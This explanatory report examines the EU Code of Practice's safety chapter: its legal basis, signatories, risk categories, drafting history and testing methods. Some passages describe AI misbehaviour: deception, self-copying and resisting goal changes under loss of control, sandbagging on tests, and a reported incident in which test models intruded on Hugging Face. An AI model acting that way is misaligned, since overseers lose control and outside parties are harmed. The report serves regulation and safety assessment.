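# Risk categories and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

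## The Code of Practice and the law behind it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook that companies developing large AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most capable models. Below, "the Code" refers to this third chapter unless the context clearly calls for the whole document.

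A company that signs the Safety and Security Chapter promises to assess at least four risks before it releases such a model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (CBRN), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria and has to justify them to the regulator.

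### Which models the law covers

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applications. A separate part covers the models these products use. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a provider, wherever it is based.

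All providers have documentation and copyright duties, and providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have heavier ones. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It lists evaluation results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among its criteria.

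Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computer chips carry out. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these a second without pause, would pass that threshold in about eleven and a half days. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a procedure in Article 52 that lets a provider argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

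Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and this threshold is becoming outdated. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar should rise as those models improve, but the compute threshold has not changed. Recital 111, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated online copy of the Act, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page,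 still sets it at 10^25. If Bertuzzi is right, the Code's procedure will increasingly apply to models some way behind the most advanced ones.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, and each of its clauses does some work.

The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". On a strict reading, this excludes harms that a much weaker model could cause just as well, such as ordinary spam. The definition's scope also changes over time, because high-impact capabilities are whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A danger that only the best model poses one year may come from dozens of cheap ones two years later, and the definition does not settle whether it is still "specific" to the most advanced models.

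The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", wording that reflects the AI Act's status as an internal-market law. The impact can arise from the models' reach or from their negative effects, whether these have already happened or are only "reasonably foreseeable". The effects that count are those on fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety and society in general. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, a risk can qualify before any harm has occurred.

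Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain includes the model's developer, the businesses that build products on the model, and the people who use those products. One model may support thousands of applications, and a dangerous ability or flaw in the model appears in all of them.

Article 3 separately defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither this definition nor that of systemic risk sets a numerical threshold, even for "significant". The examples of systemic risk on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page vary widely, and include major accidents, lowered barriers to weapons development, models that copy themselves, and the spread of discriminatory content. The definition of systemic risk therefore helps a provider decide which risks to examine, but gives much less help in deciding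 what level of each risk is unacceptable.

### The duties, and what the Code adds to them

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises providers), and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

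Article 55(1) requires a provider to mitigate risks but sets no test for when the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, goes slightly further by requiring a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of "their severity and probability" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*). The requirement to set acceptance criteria, apply them and stop if the model fails comes from the Code, whose drafters cite Article 55(1) as its legal basis.

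The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the whole Code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. Nine people led the work on the safety chapter, with Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake as chairs. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

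*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could in principle find a provider in breach of Article 55 even if the provider had followed every measure. Compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical norm that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give stronger protection because it creates a legal presumption of conformity. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code until such a standard appears.

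Article 56 originally allowed the Commission to approve a code such as this one by a formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, removed that power (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can still write common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate.

In return, signatories mainly get a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement towards signatories focuses on whether they adhere to the Code, and they can expect more trust because their measures are known. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

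### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories. Six are large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany have also signed. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. In addition to these 21, Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The list has shrunk somewhat since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories.

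These numbers are higher than the number of companies that carry out the safety procedure, because the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, and several of the 21 are small firms. Other providers may sign the chapter and name the models to which they will apply it. The Commission's list does not show which chapters each company signed, except for xAI.

Meta announced before the first list of signatories came out that it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Not signing does not exempt a provider from Article 55. The provider must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for non-signatories. Non-signatories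 may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, on the reasoning that the AI Office understands their practices less well. xAI is a non-signatory for transparency and copyright.

### The dates

The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for codes of practice, and this one was published ten weeks late. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after publication, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models or order a recall started on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

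### The four-step cycle

Measure 1.2 of the Code describes two kinds of work, one of which runs continuously from development until long after release. In this ongoing work, the signatory runs quick, often automated evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute or a stage of development. It also monitors the model after it goes on the market and takes account of serious incidents. If any of this reveals a cause for concern, the signatory investigates further.

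The other kind is the full assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before it places the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide this assessment into four steps.

1. **Identify.** The signatory lists the systemic risks that could stem from the model. The four named ones are always on the list, and it has to search for others. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.
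2. **Analyse.** It gathers evidence on each risk, from published research and incident records as well as from tests of the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. **Decide.** It applies its acceptance criteria, which for the four named risks must include measurable tiers of model capability, and leaves a safety margin for error. It has to find each risk acceptable, and the overall systemic risk as well.
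4. **Mitigate and repeat.** If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

Suppose testing shows that a model gives novices more help with a dangerous pathogen than the provider's criteria allow. The provider might train the model to refuse such requests, filter its outputs, or limit access to vetted users. It then assesses the model again, including whether a determined person could get around the new safeguards. Until the result is acceptable, the provider keeps the model off the market or releases it only with restrictions that reduce the risk enough.

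Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model further only if the risks are acceptable, so a finding that they are not can in principle halt a model before release. However, the measure does not limit the number of rounds of assessment, and the signatory itself decides when the risks are acceptable. It must repeat the assessment when the reasons for its earlier finding no longer hold, or when people start to use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.

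### The Framework and the Model Report

Providers record all this in two documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, is a provider's standing policy for its models in general. It sets out the acceptance criteria and the reasons for them, the safeguards the provider would need at each tier, and who in the company is responsible for what. It must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has yet reached, and state the assumptions behind that estimate. A signatory has to finalise the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the signatory has to review the Framework at least every 12 months to check whether the policy is still good enough and whether the company has followed it.

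The Safety and Security Model Report applies that policy to a particular model, or to several closely related ones, and the signatory must write it before release. Under Measure 7.2, the core of the report, the signatory gives "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how it decided to proceed. The report also includes evaluation results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores for itself.

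According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories are expected to publish only high-level summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is needed to reduce risks. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt.

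## The four risk categories and how they were chosen

The full assessment begins with a list of risks, which under Measure 2.1 consists of the four specified systemic risks and any others the signatory identifies in its own search. Samwald and colleagues attach no condition to the four, so even a provider that is sure its model contains no useful knowledge about pathogens has to write a scenario for CBRN harm, gather evidence and reach a conclusion. It can keep this work short, because a recital makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

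The outcome of the search depends on the signatory's judgement. Most of the controversy over the Code's risk list has been about which harms the drafters left to that judgement.

### Searching for other risks

A signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types, taken from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code adds examples that signatories "will draw upon". These include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes, the concentration of power, and illegal or false content, with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images named specifically. The signatory must also take into account published research, incidents and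 near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel.

The provider then filters the list using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Three are essential and come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing" characteristics, which strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. They cover risks that grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise faster than people can respond, set off other risks, cause damage that is hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. Appendix 1.2 gives no weights for these six and no minimum number, so two careful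 providers could reach different conclusions about the same risk.

While filtering, the signatory also considers the sources of each risk. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities (what a model can do, such as using tools or planning far ahead), ten propensities (what it tends to do, such as making things up or colluding with other models) and 13 affordances and other circumstances (such as the number of users, or how easily someone can remove the safeguards). Siméon Campos, the founder of the non-profit SaferAI, said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that he doubted he had ever seen such good lists. Each entry is a possible source of risk and does not by itself make a model dangerous. Tool use and long-range planning are also much of what makes a model useful.

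Suppose companies use a model to sort job applications, and it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Non-discrimination is among the Code's examples of fundamental rights at stake, so the risk goes on the provider's initial list. Many hiring products may run on the same model, so the bias can spread at scale and could have a significant effect across the EU. But much weaker models discriminate too, so a provider could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and take it off the list. The Code would then not require the provider to write a scenario for discrimination, analyse the risk or decide whether it is acceptable.

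A provider cannot use this argument for the four specified risks, because the filter does not apply to them. If a provider thinks a search engine would help someone planning a poisoning as much as its model would, it has to argue this in its analysis.

### What the four definitions cover

Appendix 1.4 defines the CBRN category as risks from enabling people to cause chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". The definition includes two kinds of help. A model may significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, so that someone who could not have made a weapon now can, or significantly increase the impact they achieve, so that someone who could already make a weapon makes a worse one. The help can be with materials or finished weapons, at any stage from design to use. The definition has no minimum number of casualties and no threshold for how much help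 is "significant".

The definition of cyber offence uses the same wording on lower barriers and greater impact. Again, a person typically carries out the attack and the model helps, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code that exploits them, or making it possible to attack many targets at once. Unlike the CBRN definition, this one requires attacks to be "large-scale" and "sophisticated". It gives critical infrastructure as an example of a target, but does not mention accidents or specify a harm, such as deaths or financial loss.

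The Code's definition of loss of control covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not anyone intends this. The possible causes lie mostly in the model: a mismatch with human intentions or values, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, copying or improving itself, and creating or improving other AI models autonomously. Because the definition says "reliably", it could still cover a model that people can usually control.

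The final definition of loss of control does not specify any harm. The March 2025 draft linked the category to "large-scale safety or security threats or the realisation of other systemic risks", but the final text omits those words. A provider therefore has to judge for itself how serious it would be if people could no longer stop a particular model, which depends on what the model can do and which systems it can access.

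The definition of harmful manipulation covers "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so influence over a single minister or central banker might be enough. Long exchanges with a model, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, are of particular concern. "Strategic" implies that someone has a plan, but the definition does not limit who, so it could be a government, a company or perhaps the model itself. This is the only one of the four definitions that mentions possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

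The manipulation category changed more than the others in the last round of drafting. The March 2025 version covered only manipulation that led people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken and that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. The drafters removed both conditions and included changes to beliefs as well as behaviour, so a campaign that changes what millions of people believe can now count before anyone has acted on it. They also removed large-scale fraud as an example, although a fraud that deceives a large population could still fit the new wording.

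Providers therefore measure different things across the four categories. For CBRN and cyber offence, they assess how much the model adds to what people could already do. For loss of control, they assess what people can still make the model do, and for manipulation, how the model affects people's minds. These differences make it hard to match a level of one risk with a level of another.

### From six risks to four

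The drafters published three drafts before the final text. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, dates the first to 14 November 2024. That draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could choose to add others, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The drafters were still unsure of the list and asked readers which criteria make a risk systemic, which risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

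The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into a category it renamed "loss of human oversight". It kept illegal discrimination, but only for cases that arise from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse. It also listed further risks that signatories had to consider, including privacy infringements and harm to democratic processes.

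This draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the risks. Some of their criteria came from the Act's definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as its speed and irreversibility. A third group was practical: whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. The practical criteria make sense for a document that companies have to implement within months, but they also favour risks that companies and researchers already test for, whether or not those are the most serious. The drafters removed the practical criteria from the next version because, they said, such considerations may change and may depend on each signatory's circumstances.

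In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk has to mean the same for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, and that the list might fit better in the Office's own guidelines. But the list stayed in the Code.

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reduced the required risks to four. It restored the name "loss of control" because commenters had found it clearer. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and illegal content. The drafters said they narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they considered some of the omitted risks serious but better addressed through other laws.

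| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required, with a broader definition |
| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
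| Illegal discrimination | Required | Required, with deliberate misuse excluded | For potential consideration | An example to draw on in the search |
| Privacy and democratic processes | Optional | Signatories must consider them | For potential consideration | Examples to draw on in the search |

The treatment of automated AI research also changed substantially, though this attracted less attention than the change to discrimination. The original concern was that models that do AI research could greatly speed up development, with unpredictable results. In the final text, models that autonomously create or improve other models are a possible cause of loss of control. That definition does not clearly cover a company whose models greatly accelerate its research while its staff can still direct and stop them. A provider might identify this risk in the general search, since Appendix 1.3 includes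 the capability to automate AI research among its sources and Appendix 1.1 includes the concentration of power among its examples. But the provider would have to decide that the risk was systemic.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary. Their letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, published on 25 March 2025, came from current and former members of the European Parliament from several parties and the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states in the negotiations. They wrote that the agreement was never intended to make these assessments voluntary, and that a code of practice could not narrow a text that legislators had settled.

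Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models the heavier duties cover with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. Capabilities matter to the first question, although the Commission can also designate a model because of its impact. The lawmakers held that once a model is covered, its provider must deal with any systemic risk it poses, including risks to rights, without a further test of severity or significance. In their view, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, works in the same way.

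The third draft required signatories to select other systemic risks if they could reasonably foresee them and if the risks were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so selection was not entirely voluntary. But providers judged for themselves whether both conditions were met, and the phrase "potential consideration" in the appendix's heading did not encourage a strict reading. The digital-rights group CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), argued that the specificity condition discouraged providers from assessing risks to rights.

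The drafters' case for a short list rests mainly on the definition in Article 3(65). The chairs and vice-chairs restated it on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page when the final text came out. They described the core of the definition as the link to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

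Both sides' readings of the Act have a problem. If a systemic risk is any large-scale harm from a powerful model, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are almost redundant. If only harms that are new at the frontier count, it is hard to explain why Recital 110 mentions discrimination and harm to privacy, which weaker models can also cause. The drafters' narrower reading is somewhat stronger, because it relies on the wording of Article 3(65), and a recital can only help to interpret an article. But Article 3(65) also names fundamental rights, so even on the narrow reading a provider cannot exclude a harm to rights that depends on advanced capabilities.

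CDT maintained that such harms exist, citing research on prejudice against African-American English. In that research, larger models could show more prejudice against the dialect even though they processed it better. This is useful evidence against the assumption that bias will disappear as models improve. It does not quite establish that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since a harm that increases with scale can also be present in small models.

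The claim that other laws already deal with the omitted risks is easier to check, and CDT's reply to it is strong. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a company that sells a hiring tool to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, a company that builds on that model may be unable to do much about it, and may not even know about it. The third draft required model providers to document how they look for biases in their training data, but not to share this documentation with the companies that build on their models.

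The other laws also have gaps. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act covers companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and does not require them to assess such risks. The General Data Protection Regulation can apply to AI models, but data-protection authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside it. CDT's argument shows that these laws leave some harms uncovered. This is a good reason to want a broader Code, but it cannot settle what "specific" means in the Act.

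The drafters had also defended the shorter list by saying it would make compliance easy, because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, answered that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content in a meaningful way. A list based on existing company practice will leave out risks that companies have neglected. However, a provider that has spent years testing for bioweapons risk can give the AI Office better evidence on that risk than on, for example, its model's effect on freedom of expression.

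The same letter responded to the argument that harms to rights arise in finished products and are therefore the responsibility of the companies that make them. Its signatories replied that such risks also come from how developers train and fine-tune the model, and that the Act gives model providers their own duty regardless of the duties of others. They also objected that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so they would probably miss any risk not on the provider's list.

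### What the final text conceded

The critics succeeded in widening the search for risks. The March wording about "potential consideration" is gone, and signatories must now look for other risks instead of waiting until one seems reasonably foreseeable. Risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole are now among the five types from which every signatory must compile its list. Samwald and colleagues also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples. In a recital, signatories are asked to interpret the whole appendix in good faith where there is doubt.

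Several smaller changes go in the same direction. The sources of risk now include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the Code lists disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. The contributing characteristics now include reach, which partly answers the complaint that the drafters cared only about capabilities. The new definition of harmful manipulation adds some threats to democracy to the required list, but only those that work by influencing people. A model that mistakenly gives voters wrong information about polling stations would probably not qualify, because the distortion would not be strategic.

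In the final text, the drafters did not return discrimination to the required risks, and they kept specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. Providers must define measurable tiers only for the four specified risks. The provider in the hiring example has to put discrimination on its initial list and examine it, but it may still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

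The lawmakers would presumably still object to that, but the concession has some practical value, because the AI Office can more easily question a provider that considered discrimination and dismissed it than one that was never required to consider it.

### An incident between two categories

Even the four required risks overlap. Deception, for example, can cause loss of control and is also a means of harmful manipulation. A model that misled its developer's managers to avoid being shut down could fall under both.

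The problem arose for cyber offence in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking part in a test intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a cyber intrusion, but the definition of cyber offence does not mainly describe intrusions that AI models carry out during a test. Hugging Face had earlier commented on the Code's first list of systemic risks in *EU AI Act* (2024).

That definition refers to "enabling" attacks, and its examples involve malicious actors who get help from a model. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum set of examples, so an attack with no human attacker could still count. It is more doubtful whether a single intrusion is "large-scale", but it may be evidence that the model could take part in larger attacks.

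The loss of control category applies if the testers could not reliably direct the models, even if they could still shut the models down, because the definition says "direct, modify, or shut down". It is strong evidence for loss of control if the models went beyond clear limits in their instructions, but if the instructions left room for attacks on outside systems, whoever designed the test is partly at fault.

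It is better to assess such an incident under both headings, and nothing in Appendix 1.4 prevents this. Cyber offence covers the skill that made the intrusion possible, and loss of control covers the failure to keep that skill within bounds. The choice matters because the two risks need different safeguards. A provider that treated the incident only as cyber offence might vet its customers more strictly or refuse more requests for help with hacking, but neither step would do much about a model that attacks an outside company during the provider's own tests. To address that, the provider needs to isolate the test environment better, monitor what the model does, and train it to respect limits. Other signatories also have reason to look at the case, since Measure 2.1 calls for them to consider incidents involving similar models when they search for risks of their own.

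## How a provider estimates each risk

After listing its risks, a provider must estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Under Measures 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 of the Code, it writes scenarios, does background research, runs tests, analyses how the harm would come about, and then estimates the risk. The Code allows these steps to overlap and calls for providers to repeat some of them, for instance when a surprising test result suggests a new scenario.

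### Scenarios and background research

Measure 2.2, which is one sentence long, requires a signatory to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk on its list. The signatory decides how many to write and in how much detail. A CBRN scenario might involve a science graduate without laboratory experience who uses the model for months to plan an attack. A loss-of-control scenario might involve a model that does research inside the company and copies itself to an outside server.

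The choice of scenario affects how demanding the testing has to be. Under Appendix 3.2, the testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people who misuse it in the scenario. In a cyber scenario, fairly simple prompts may be enough if the attacker is a teenager working alone, but the testers may have to retrain the model and connect it to specialist tools if the attacker is a professional group. A provider can also skip the outside evaluation by treating a new model as similarly safe to an older one, but only if it foresees no materially different scenario. A provider that writes only mild scenarios therefore makes its later work easier. The Code sets no minimum set of scenarios, so to challenge this the AI Office would have to argue that the provider's choice was not "appropriate".

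Measure 3.1 then asks for "model-independent information", meaning information that isn't tied to one model. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts, surveys of the public, and market analyses of what other companies' models can do. (The list also includes reviews of training data, which is odd, since a provider's training data is about as model-dependent as information gets.)

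Measure 3.2 requires the provider to draw on this research when designing tests. The research also provides the baseline for any claim about what the model adds, because a provider cannot say how much easier its model makes a cyberattack without knowing what attackers can already do with existing tools.

### Tests of the model

Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, which may examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how it affects people. The Code's examples include question-and-answer sets, simulations, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model's safeguards. Some testing must be open-ended, so that the provider might find behaviour it wasn't looking for.

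Under Appendix 3, a result must be accurate within the test and a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it. The testers also have to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against "sandbagging", where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

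Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the provider searched early and still found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Different risks need different tests. Cyber offence is probably the easiest of the four to test directly, because a provider can build a copy of a company network and see whether the model breaks in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a biological weapon, so providers ask the model questions or run human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. Providers then have to judge how far success at the stand-in task would carry over to a real weapon.

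To estimate the risk of loss of control, a provider needs to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere. The Code's methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. These can show that a trait is possible and how to detect it, but not how often it occurs in the provider's own model.

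Tests of manipulation generally need human participants, because the effect is a change in what someone believes or does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. A provider could use a ranking like this as evidence about its own model, but it would still have to consider whether political opinions are the right thing to measure.

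### How well existing tests cover the four risks

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned an outside expert to review the available safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is based on the Code's third draft and does not represent the Commission's views. Vanschoren described testing for cyber offence as quite mature, with industry-wide test suites that use established catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques. He found several efforts under way to test for CBRN risks and judged tests for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage.

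Some of his examples for those last two risks are rather indirect. For loss of control, he cites the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. A model with a long time horizon can do more damage if it gets out of control, but the measure is little help in predicting whether it will. For manipulation, he includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods but not whether anyone believes them.

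Vanschoren's main proposal is a "dual trigger" for deciding which models count as posing systemic risk, based on both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies, as shown by safety benchmarks. To keep costs down, every general-purpose model would go through a fairly cheap first screening, including quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a capability threshold, or meant for high-risk uses, would go on to the expensive tests for specific risks. He wants both triggers because a model below the frontier in general ability can still be dangerous in one area. For the same reason, general scores are a poor substitute for tests of a particular risk when a provider estimates that risk.

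Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured the gap. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies report, left out tests of pure coding and mathematics, and chose five of the rest. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

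Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each one tests, using the Code's categories. The study has 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, slightly fewer than the Code's final text. The researchers then compared three AI models against the experts' labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole set because it agreed with them most closely. Its agreement score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The Code doesn't link capabilities and tendencies to the four risks, so the researchers decided which belong to each risk.

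| Risk | Questions linked to the risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the most closely related capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17, on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31, on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0, on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

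Prandi and colleagues concluded that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping. But the 88.2% for manipulation is misleading, because about 94% of the questions behind it test for hallucination (making things up) or discriminatory bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which the study counts because a wrong answer is a false statement, but a factual mistake isn't manipulation. The total also adds up the counts for five labels, and may count some questions more than once because a question can have several labels. The last column of the table is a better guide, and its figures for all four risks are far below 1%.

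The low numbers for the other risks also need some care. The count of 17 for CBRN partly reflects the study's selection of six benchmarks, which leaves out SecureBio, a biosecurity test. The study's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic report SecureBio results. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Their study is good evidence that a provider could not satisfy Measure 3.2 with the popular public benchmarks of 2025, but much weaker evidence about what providers test in private.

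### From the model to the harm

A well-designed test shows only what a model does in the test. Under Measure 3.3, the provider is expected to connect test results to possible harm through "systemic risk modelling", a structured way of setting out the paths by which a risk might materialise. Many people in the field call this threat modelling. The provider breaks each of its scenarios into the steps that have to happen, then uses the background research and test results to judge how likely each step is.

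In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly divided political persuasion into two steps. A voter has to get the message ("receive") and then find it convincing ("accept"). The researchers used these steps to compare the cost of persuading large numbers of voters through chatbots with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Most persuasion experiments measure only the second step, because the participants have already agreed to have the conversation.

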